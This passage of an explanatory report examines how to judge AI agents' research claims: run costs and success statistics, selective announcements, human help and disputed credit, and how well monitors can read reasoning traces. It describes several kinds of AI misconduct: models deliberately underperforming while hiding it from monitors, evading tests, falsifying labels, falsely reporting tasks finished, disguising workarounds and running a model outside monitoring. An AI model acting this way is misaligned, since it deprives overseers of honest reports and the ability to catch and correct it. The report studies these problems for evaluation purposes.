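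Repeating runs is also expensive. In the study by Li and colleagues, a run by Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $90 on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 390 runs of each agent. At $90 a run, that is about $35,000 per agent for a single task. With three runs per agent, she can conclude very little, since even three successes out of three are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 37%.

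Reporting only the best attempt at each task can also hide how inconsistent a model is. Li and colleagues found that the strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart when they averaged three attempts at each task, but only 0.122 apart when they took the best one. The weaker models could often produce a good solution but did so less consistently.

When evaluators have few runs, they can try to learn more from each one. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The tool puts a run's recorded events on a single timeline, adds an AI judge's labels describing what the agent was doing, and links each label to the passage it came from.

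They tried it on one long run of the kind described in the previous section, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to write its own paper on an unpublished paper's research question. The main agent launched 79 sub-agents to carry out parts of the work, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens. The human operator sent 57 messages, many to sort out permissions and access to tools. Writing and reviewing the manuscript took roughly three quarters of the tokens counted as new work, while coming up with a solution took only about 22,000. The judge labelled just two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses.

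None of this is visible in the finished paper, but its references do reveal a weakness. Pilditch and colleagues could not confirm 18 of the 46 in three public databases, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the source.

The timeline describes only one run, so its 580 labelled outputs are not independent tests of the agent. Pilditch and colleagues say their tool doesn't make up for a lack of repeated runs. The judge classified each output five times and gave the same label every time for 82% of them, but it could have made the same mistake each time.

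Pilditch and colleagues suggest several reasons why so little of the recorded work went into new ideas. The agent may prefer practical tasks and writing, or its harness may support scientific work poorly. The judge may also have missed some hypotheses, because it gave each output only one main label. An evaluator could test these explanations by changing the harness, running the agent more times and having experts label the outputs. But the agent may also have developed its ideas in reasoning that the transcript didn't record, and further analysis of the action log couldn't show whether it did.

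## What does a correct result tell us about the system that produced it?

A correct result shows that a system has produced such a result at least once. *About FrontierMath* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says that AI's contributions to mathematics up to July 2026 "function as an existence proof". Readers of an announcement usually also conclude that the system can produce such results on request. They can be wrong about this even when the result is correct, because the developer may have picked one success from among many failures, people may have done part of the work, or the key idea may have come from somebody else.

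### Successes without failures

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving a hard problem in any one attempt. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A developer who can run that many attempts will probably have a success to announce, but a customer who runs the agent once on a similar problem has only a 2% chance of getting a solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained about this in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

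The ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 are an example. OpenAI called them "a selection" and estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. It did not say how many attempts the model made. Ten solutions would be a 50% success rate if the model tried 20 problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000. At the same average cost, 990 failures would have added about $200,000, which is little for a company that spent millions on Navier–Stokes. An extremely low success rate per problem is unlikely, because mathematics has a limited number of open problems of that standing, but the model may have tried each one many times.

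Other groups have also published their failures. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent that writes proofs in Lean. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark by Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems that were still open. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Epoch then let Astra try again, often with more money, and it eventually solved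 five.

| System and problems | Tried | Solved | Cost disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | None given |
| GPT-6 Astra, benchmark run | 68 | 2 | About $20,000 in total |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch's attempts | 68, most of them repeatedly | 5 | Over $220,000 in total |
| Internal version of Astra, August results | Not disclosed | 10 | About $2,000 for the solutions |

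The two costs for Epoch's tests include failed attempts, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's $2,000. Epoch's cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $405, $47, $154, $363 and $617. If Epoch had reported only these attempts, it could have announced five solved problems for $1,586, less than 1% of what it spent.

### What 2 out of 68 can show

The exact 95% confidence interval for a success rate of 2 out of 68 is about 0.4% to 10.2%. If the true rate were 0.4%, a model would solve two or more of the problems only about one time in forty. If the true rate were 10.2%, a model would solve two or fewer about equally rarely. The interval assumes that the 68 conjectures are a random sample of similar ones, but Bloom picked them by hand, and seven concern the same kind of object, so one new idea might solve several. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger.

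Solving two problems when the other models solved none is also weak evidence that Astra is better. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one model would solve both about half the time. Epoch's repeated attempts are more informative. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. The other models each failed at both problems with one attempt at each, which would be surprising if they were as good at these problems as Astra.

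The repeats also show that the chance of success varies from problem to problem and is not 3% for each. Astra solved a third conjecture in two attempts out of four and two more in one out of three, but it solved none of 56 others in 172 attempts. If every attempt had a 3% chance of success, the chance of six successes out of six would be less than one in a billion. When a developer announces a single solved problem, its system may solve that problem every time or only once in fifty attempts, and running the system on it again would show which.

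Comparing success rates also requires knowing how hard the problems were. AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5% on Erdős problems is close to Astra's 3%, but AlphaProof Nexus tried whatever statements people had already formalised. Bloom has criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems that AI systems had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Even the count of nine depends on what counts as a problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four and settled two of the three parts of another.

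A score can also be too low, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's unit-distance proof. The written proof was 18 pages long, but a later formal version was 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model with a $300 budget could solve such a problem but score zero because it couldn't formalize the proof within that budget.

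The budget had to be fixed in advance too. In the benchmark run, Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, which was over the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software tracked spending with GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high, and let the model overspend. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and left this solution out of the score. Someone free to choose the budget after seeing the results could have set it at $450 and reported three solutions.

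By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them through OpenAI's October release. Since Bloom had chosen the problems in August, nobody can say that OpenAI picked easy ones for the list afterwards. But 17 out of 68 isn't the success rate of any one system. It combines everyone's successes, and no one knows how many people tried, with which models or at what cost. (OpenAI did give a rough total for the October release as a whole, about 4,000 problems.)

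A low success rate matters less when answers are easy to check. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solved problem costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom think may be modest for an important problem. Lean rejects the failed attempts with almost no effort. The same success rate would be nearly useless for a task that only an expert can check, because the expert would have to find about three correct answers in every 100 attempts.

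One of the ten August results settled a central open question in group theory, a branch of algebra, by proving that *non-sofic groups* exist. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a comment saying that two models that were already public, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, later proved this too in ordinary chat sessions. If so, the result was less specific to Astra than the announcement suggested. OpenAI's contribution was partly to ask the question, and anyone who tried it later had the advantage of knowing that an AI system could answer it.

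### How much of the work was the system's own?

Choosing the problem is one kind of human help. OpenAI describes several others in its account of the Navier–Stokes effort.

| What OpenAI's staff did | How it may have helped |
|---|---|
| Chose the open Millennium problems after hearing that someone had solved two | It directed the effort at problems that now looked solvable |
| Asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down | Some agents were sure to work on the version that turned out to be provable |
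| Added easier problems, including the one about the Euler equations | The agents produced a result they could build on |
| Judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it and gave them the Euler result | More agents worked on it, from a better starting point |
| Switched to a further-trained version of the model during the effort | The agents became more capable partway through |
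| Encouraged groups to try different approaches | Fewer agents repeated the same idea |
| Used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and put them into new prompts | Agents could combine ideas that no group had found alone |

The group that found the proof had received insights from the other groups in this way. OpenAI stresses that these insights came from the agents' own intermediate results. None of the steps in the table requires a person to write any mathematics, and perhaps nobody did. But several require judging which direction is promising, which is a large part of what a research supervisor does. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both "autonomous" and "under their direction", meaning the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

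Whether both descriptions can be true depends on what "autonomous" means. By OpenAI's account, the Navier–Stokes proof was autonomous in the sense that no person supplied a mathematical idea. It was not autonomous in the stricter sense that nobody intervened after the first prompt, though Astra's solutions in the benchmark run were. A still stricter definition would require the system to choose its own problem, but people chose the problems in both cases. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is the harder part of much mathematical research, and their benchmark doesn't test it.

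To find out how much people intervened, an outsider would need a dated list of every prompt and other human action, with the model version in use and the results that staff passed from one group to another. This list is a small part of the action log. It would be far shorter than the 130 billion tokens the agents produced, and an outsider could read it without their reasoning traces. OpenAI evidently kept at least the prompts, since it offered to show them all to two mathematicians working on related problems.

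The list would show what people did but not how much it helped. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the effort with one kind of help removed, for instance without passing insights between groups, and see how often the agents still succeeded. This would be very expensive for Navier–Stokes but more practical for the Euler problem, which took far fewer agents. Even then, a single repeat could succeed or fail by chance.

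### Where did the idea come from?

The two mathematicians were Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had been using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on the same family of fluid equations. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They announced it late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

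Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress the week before and adopted their method. According to Axios, Buckmaster also raised the concern that private material from the pair's work in Codex might have played a role.

OpenAI denies having seen the pair's unpublished work and says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," said Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company. OpenAI recognises that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. It also said its models were unlikely to have improved partly through training on "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products, but that it could not rule this out. De-identified data has had the details that show whose it is removed.

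Comparing the proofs doesn't settle the matter. For the Euler equations, OpenAI proved a different result, without an outside force, and Bubeck said its method was also totally different. For Navier–Stokes, Howlett reports that OpenAI's method is similar to the pair's. But there is an innocent explanation for any similarity. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities by adding up an infinite series of layers. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the total force in their construction was not smooth. Both teams set out to make it smooth, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

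Differences between the proofs wouldn't rule out an influence either. A model might learn from somebody's drafts that an approach works, then carry it out in its own way. A rumour that the problem had been solved, or that using a force was the way to solve it, could also save weeks of work, even if no one shared any of their proof. The dated prompts would help here because they would show whether and when staff began to favour the version with a force.

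The reasoning trace and action log wouldn't help with the question about training. Training on a text makes small changes to a model's weights, normally with no record of which text caused which change. Suppose that an agent's reasoning trace contains the sentence "Try a series of layers and choose them so that the forces cancel." The agent could have written it after working the idea out, after reading Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation during the run, or because a user's draft had been in the training data. If the agent had opened the dissertation, the action log would show it, but the other two cases could look exactly the same in both records. The absence of such a sentence wouldn't settle the question either.

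OpenAI's training records could settle whether its model was trained on the pair's work. An auditor could check whether the pair's settings allowed OpenAI to use their sessions, and search the training data for distinctive passages from their drafts. Axios notes that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default and that users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. OpenAI says it began training its internal model on 28 August, six days after the pair had their verified Euler proof, so the data could have been available in time, but the dates don't show that it was used. De-identification makes the search harder, especially if OpenAI rewrote or summarised the text. Training the same model without the data and repeating the effort would be a cleaner test, but it would cost far more than the original work.

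### An enzyme that others had studied

Two weeks later, a similar dispute began in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, first attracted attention as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

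Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave it five known ones to start from. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists then analysed and tested the finding, which they named ART. They have not established what ART does.

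In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article from The New York Times, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He said he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes with Claude. His group had found the repeats and the associated protein more than a year earlier, partly by analysing the same 2022 experiment that Claude later used, and had also given Claude this unpublished information. The newspaper reviewed messages and other material that seemed to confirm Claude had been extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

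Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. This denial is firmer than OpenAI's because it rules out any training on user transcripts, but outsiders can't check it without the training records.

A finding can also be new to the literature but already known to specialists. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the enzyme was known from earlier research. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes he had found. Anthropic says the new finding is the link with the repeats. If Mestre's account is right, Claude was not the first to see that link, though it may have found it independently.

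Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had used his work. He thought it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's technical report are senior molecular biologists. Their choice of a promising enzyme family and five good examples could have narrowed the search considerably. According to the Irish Times, the scientists didn't describe the precise prompts, so it is hard to judge how much these choices narrowed it.

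Anthropic has evidence from inside the run. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it more believable that Claude could spot the pattern without having seen it before. But a model that had learned about these enzymes in training might also examine the DNA and remark on the repeats, and its training might have made it more likely to consider them important.

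An experiment could test the agents' ability to make such discoveries without settling where this one came from. An evaluator could insert several kinds of invented oddities, which no draft or paper could have described, into a large set of DNA sequences, then count how many the agents find and how many false alarms they raise. If the agents found most of them with a broad prompt and no further help, Anthropic's claim about what Claude can do would be fairly well supported, even if Mestre's group had found the enzymes first.

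The two disputes also show a gap in the common safeguard of testing models on open problems. Epoch uses these problems because the literature contains no complete solution that a model could have memorised, and as of October 2026 every model it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than the first solution. This protects well against published answers but less well against an unpublished draft that a researcher has pasted into a chatbot, because the draft can contain most of the answer to a problem that is still open to everyone else.

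### What would support the larger claim?

A developer that wants to show what its system can do, rather than what it has done once, could start by settling the list of problems before the first run. If it wants to keep the list secret, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the file containing it and release the file afterwards, so that anyone can confirm the list hasn't changed. It would also state the budget for each problem, the number of attempts and the help staff may give. Then it would report every attempt, including those that crashed. Adamczewski and Bloom disclosed that they left crashed attempts out of their counts for the repeated runs. This omission matters because long runs on hard problems have more time to crash.

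According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14, and two outside laboratories tested the results. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 68% to 99.8%. This supports a high success rate on similar targets if Anthropic chose the 15 before it knew how the designs performed and counted every target it tried.

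It is better still if outsiders choose the problems and run the systems themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how the organisers of First Proof did this in their second round. The organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Even this figure needs care, because it counts every problem that any of the four systems solved. If each system solved a different two problems, the combined score would be eight out of ten.

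To measure a success rate of 3% to within one percentage point, an evaluator would need about 1,100 comparable problems, but only 652 were open on Bloom's website. At $300 each, a single round would cost about $330,000. She could use easier problems, which are more plentiful, but would then have to assume that success on those predicts success on the hard ones.

Outsiders also need access to the system. Developers can arrange this before public release, as they did when Epoch tested a pre-release version of Astra. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was still in training when OpenAI announced the result, and one version started the work while a later one finished it. To make a repeat possible, OpenAI would have to keep a copy of each version it used and let an outside evaluator run those copies on problems the evaluator chooses.

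## Would publishing the reasoning make the evaluation reliable?

The reasoning trace is the part of a run's record most likely to show why an agent did something, so publishing it could make the evaluation more reliable. How much it would help depends on how much readers can learn from a trace, which researchers at OpenAI have tried to measure.

### What a reader of the reasoning can detect

They measure *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can predict or detect a system's behaviour from what the observer can see. This is a lower standard than *faithfulness*, which requires the trace to describe accurately how the model reached its answer. A trace can omit much of that process and still show that the model cheated.

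In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues had one model do a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first had done. To score the monitor, they needed to know the right answer, and they found three ways to determine it.

An *intervention* test changes something in the task to see whether the change influences the model. For example, the researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the D answers. Nobody can tell which ones, so the monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags 71% of the D answers. This scoring is lenient. If the model actually follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint is behind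 94% of the D answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get full marks.

A *process* test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One question asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, must move to cover 1,000 metres in a lifetime of two millionths of a second. Dividing the distance by the lifetime gives a speed faster than light, so a model that answers correctly has almost certainly used relativity. Experts listed three ways to use it here, and the monitor has to find one of them in the trace.

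In an *outcome-property* test, the result itself reveals the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes all the tests anyway, the model must have got around them, and the monitor should detect that. The task has to be truly impossible, or the researchers will count an honest solution as cheating.

A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues call the scores of monitors that saw only actions and final answers "middling". Monitors that saw only the reasoning did significantly better, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor.

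The researchers also followed two OpenAI models through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the traces. Guan and colleagues concluded that this training did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use, but they stress that they studied only two runs.

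Reasoning traces can also change how an evaluator interprets a good result. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. But in Apollo's tests at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 41% of samples. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo therefore didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. An evaluator without the traces would have had much less reason for doubt. In August 2026, after reviewing the records of OpenAI agents that had misbehaved in a security test, METR was able to describe what seemed to have motivated them.

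### What traces leave out

Even in 2025, some influences barely showed in the traces. In one set of intervention tests, models read anecdotes from an online forum and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers included the user's opinion, or presented the user as the writer, to see whether the model would take the user's side. OpenAI reported very low monitorability on these tests. Guan and colleagues also found undetectable lies in tasks that the model couldn't complete because its tools were broken. A model can claim to have finished without working anything out, so it may write nothing about the lie.

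Astra's traces are even less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged at launch that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its traces were shorter, and some were empty or nearly so. When the traces were equally long, the gap narrowed or closed in most tests, but not in a few. In one of the exceptions, the planted hint was a patient's own diagnosis. Astra's answers shifted towards that diagnosis, while the trace gave a rationale that seemed independent of it. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did.

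Astra also relies less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well the models could solve competition maths problems without writing any reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

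This matters more for the agent's conduct in a two-day run than for its mathematics. A long proof takes far more than half an hour of human thought, so the agent probably has to write out much of its reasoning. But it could decide to look at the answer key without writing anything, because that decision takes almost no reasoning.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When Astra was told to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else, its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and it still answered correctly.

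This ability makes a clean reasoning trace weaker evidence that a model is doing its best. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide the sabotage from a monitor that could read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is underperforming on purpose, and the monitor finds nothing. If the monitor catches 99% of such cases and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 0.05%. If it catches only 11%, still with no false alarms, the chance falls only to about 4.5%.

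OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But when Astra had to solve a secret maths problem that needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output during a coding task, a monitor that saw everything and was looking for irrelevant maths always detected it. OpenAI infers that Astra can probably hide only misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, replies that written reasoning can help with a bad plan without revealing it, just as someone plotting a revolution can usefully write down the train timetable in a notebook that the secret police will read.

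The commentary also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". Part of the worry is about how developers will build later models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more internal computation before it writes the next word. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces. The experts mainly feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until no readable reasoning was left. Publishing such a model's trace would be nearly useless for evaluating it.

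### When a trace misleads its reader

Seeing an agent's reasoning can also make an evaluator's verdict worse. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) gave agents 200 long tasks in ordinary software, such as medical imaging and accounting programs. The agents often stopped early and claimed to have finished, so the researchers had a second model review screenshots of the whole run, decide whether the task was complete and, if it wasn't, tell the agent what was missing. This raised the pass rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 11.5% to 14.0%. The researchers withheld the agent's reasoning from the second model because they found that the reasoning biased its assessment.

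The agents that installed the software had a similar problem. An agent might report success even though a screenshot would show the program still waiting at a setup screen.

These findings are consistent with OpenAI's because the monitors checked for different things. An evaluator can see on the screen whether a task is finished, so the trace adds little except the agent's own belief that it has finished. But the trace may be the only evidence of whether the agent meant to cheat. An evaluator who wants to assess both could judge the output first and read the trace afterwards, so that the agent's belief doesn't influence the judgment of whether the task is finished.

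A monitor looking for misconduct can still miss it when the model describes it as harmless. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra had instructions to start running a model outside the monitoring system. It presented the change as a permitted test while also doing genuine work, and a specialised monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions didn't flag it. Astra also tends to describe workarounds for coding restrictions as routine code cleanup, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote openly that it was bypassing the restriction.

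### Who would read it?

The Navier–Stokes agents' 130 billion tokens come to about 98 billion words. Correio Braziliense's *OpenAI mobiliza milhares de agentes de IA para solucionar problema matemático* (2026) compares this to the contents of about a million books. One person reading full-time, at 2,000 hours a year, would need about 3,250 years to read them.

Reading the output of one average agent, about 13 million tokens, would take four months. The 2.7 million messages are less to read than the full output of all the agents, but at a minute each they would still take over 22 working years. Anyone using this material has to read a sample or have another AI system read it.

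In 1,000 hours, a reviewer can read about 15 million words, or one in every 6,500. If she picks passages at random, she can estimate how common something is. For example, if 5% of passages discuss how someone will grade the work, a sample of 400 would typically put the figure between 3% and 7%. But she will almost certainly miss anything that happened only once, such as a message that brought in the key idea from outside.

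She can do better by using the action log to decide where to look. In the weather example, she would start with what the agent wrote just before it deleted the test. This approach misses decisions that don't appear in the log, such as a decision not to try something.

An AI monitor could process the whole record, but a model that can take in a million tokens at a time would have to read it in 130,000 pieces and might miss a plan that several agents made together. False alarms are another problem. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 agents cheated, and the monitor judges 99% of cheats and 99% of honest agents correctly. It would score 0.98 on Guan and colleagues' scale. It would probably catch all ten cheats, but it would also accuse about 100 honest agents, so only about one accusation in eleven would be right. A person would then have to read the flagged passages, which is manageable.

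The choice of monitor also matters. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's models, because monitor and agent may share quirks of language. They also found that a weak monitor did better with more time to think, and that the extra time helped more if it could read the agent's reasoning. This is encouraging for outsiders, who may have to monitor a strong new model with an older, weaker one.

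### Why a summary is weaker evidence

A summary is much shorter than a trace and can be easier to follow. The UK AI Security Institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

But a reader who sees only a summary depends on the model that wrote it as well as on the agent. Suppose the weather agent wrote in its trace, "This test keeps failing, so I'll remove it for now and put it back before the engineer looks." A summary might say that the agent adjusted the tests while debugging. That would be true, but the reader wouldn't know that the agent planned to hide the removal from the engineer. The developer chooses and instructs the model that writes the summary, and may have legitimate reasons to leave things out, such as making the agent's model harder to copy. A summary can also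 hide warning signs in the trace, such as an abrupt change of style.

When the institute tested Astra through the interface that customers use, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had planned to use these summaries for monitoring, and warned that such gaps could undermine that monitoring if they continued after release.

Guan and colleagues' results don't show how much a summary loses. They left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because customers could see only summaries of their reasoning. In the closest comparison, they asked a model follow-up questions after it had finished, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question than when they could read only its reply. OpenAI concluded that models aren't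 forthcoming in their answers to users but reveal more in their reasoning. This is only indirect evidence about summaries, which are also written for users but by a different model.

A developer could compare summaries with full traces fairly easily. It would take runs in which it already knew which agents had cheated, show the same monitor first the summaries and then the full traces, and count how many of those agents the monitor caught each time.

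### Could publication spoil the traces?

OpenAI describes the reasoning trace as a private space where the model can think without punishment. If customers could read the trace, the developer would have a reason to train the model not to write anything embarrassing in it. OpenAI pointed to this danger when it first hid its models' reasoning.

Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its traces became drastically shorter, and later in training some consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel". In another experiment, they penalised a model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell in only one of 13 evaluations, and only slightly, perhaps because those topics seldom came up during training. So strong general pressure can make the trace useless for monitoring, though mild pressure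 on a few topics may do little harm.

A model might also change its trace without any such training if it is told that someone is reading the trace. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy computer system and used a monitor that could see only its reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a note saying that this kind of monitor was present, without asking Astra to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught all of them. But in the test of deliberate mistakes, a similar note made no clear difference.

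Some evidence suggests that reasoning traces can remain monitorable when users can read them. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, both let users read their models' full reasoning. In Guan and colleagues' tests without tools, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking were, given the length of their traces, about as monitorable as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, whose traces are hidden. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning was also visible, did worst. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

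Developers could avoid most of the pressure on training by showing traces only to outside evaluators. This wouldn't fully solve the problem of awareness, because the evaluators and the developer would still read the traces. OpenAI already uses internal tools to monitor all of Astra's work, including its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that models may also learn about monitoring from their training data, which may now contain many descriptions of it.

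Publishing traces that already exist, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes traces, would not change them. But later models might learn to expect that their traces will be published too, and this could change what they write.

### What a trace adds to each claim

A reasoning trace adds almost nothing to a check of whether an output is correct, because correctness depends on the output alone. A referee might use the trace to find a step where the model's confidence was low. But the trace could also persuade her that a bad proof is good, so she should check the proof before reading the trace.

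An evaluator also can't learn much from a trace about how often a system succeeds. For that, they need the number of attempts, which a list of runs and results provides. The trace can help them interpret the success rate, for example by showing that a model guessed or failed on purpose, although Astra can hide deliberate failure when told to.

A trace is moderately useful for judging whether the system did the work itself. It can show an idea developing over many steps, or an agent picking up a suggestion from its prompt. But the test with the patient's diagnosis showed that a model can move towards somebody else's answer and write out reasons that look like its own. The dated prompts and the action log are better evidence of outside help, though none of these records can rule out an influence from training.

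A trace is least useful for judging whether a result is new. The agent may mention an earlier paper that gives the evaluator a lead, but if it doesn't, she still has to search the literature.

Publishing the reasoning would help most in judging how the system behaved, especially when its actions could have an innocent explanation. A passage in which an agent plans to cheat is strong evidence that an evaluator may not find anywhere else. The absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved honestly, and it is weaker for Astra than for earlier models. The action log alone may be enough to identify openly destructive acts. Deliberate underperformance is the hardest to detect. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on software tasks and avoid detection, the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring system flagged only 2.1% of the cases, even though it had access to both the reasoning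 and the actions.

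## How far can a developer's announcement be relied on?

Most people learn about a long AI run only from the developer's announcement. They can judge the announcement by the evidence that comes with it and by how reliable the developer's earlier announcements were. Three OpenAI announcements in 2025 and 2026 misled readers to some extent, although nobody has shown that the solutions, scores or theorem behind them were wrong.

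### Ten problems that already had solutions

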